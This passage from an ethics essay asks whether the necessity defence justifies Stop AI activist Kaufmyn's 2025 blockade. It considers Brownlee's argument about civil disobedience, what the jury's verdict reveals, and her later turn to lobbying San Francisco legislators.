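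Brownlee replies that everything depends on the cause, and that someone consistently committed to justice will break the law only for a very good reason. This is persuasive about Parks but less so about AI, because people equally committed to justice disagree about whether the danger is real and whether a blockade reduces it.

Only some of the legal reasons therefore carry over to ethics. A state of mind is hard to prove in court, but a protester who knows her own motives can disregard that difficulty. She still has to consider that people's forecasts are unreliable and that other groups may follow her example for causes she opposes.

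What we can learn from Kaufmyn's conviction depends on whether the jury considered necessity, which the press accounts leave unclear. If the jurors did consider it, they rejected her defence after hearing an eminent expert, which is modest evidence about what a reasonable person would believe. It would be stronger evidence if we knew which element they rejected, because they could have accepted that AI is dangerous and still thought she should have moved to the sidewalk. If the judge did not let them consider necessity, the verdict shows only that she did what she had always admitted doing.

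At the press conference after her sentencing, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was turning from the companies' executives to San Francisco's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who had once come to her divorce party. City supervisors cannot halt AI development around the world, and her new plan does not show that she was wrong to block a door in 2025. But it would make it harder for her to argue to another jury that she had no lawful alternative left.
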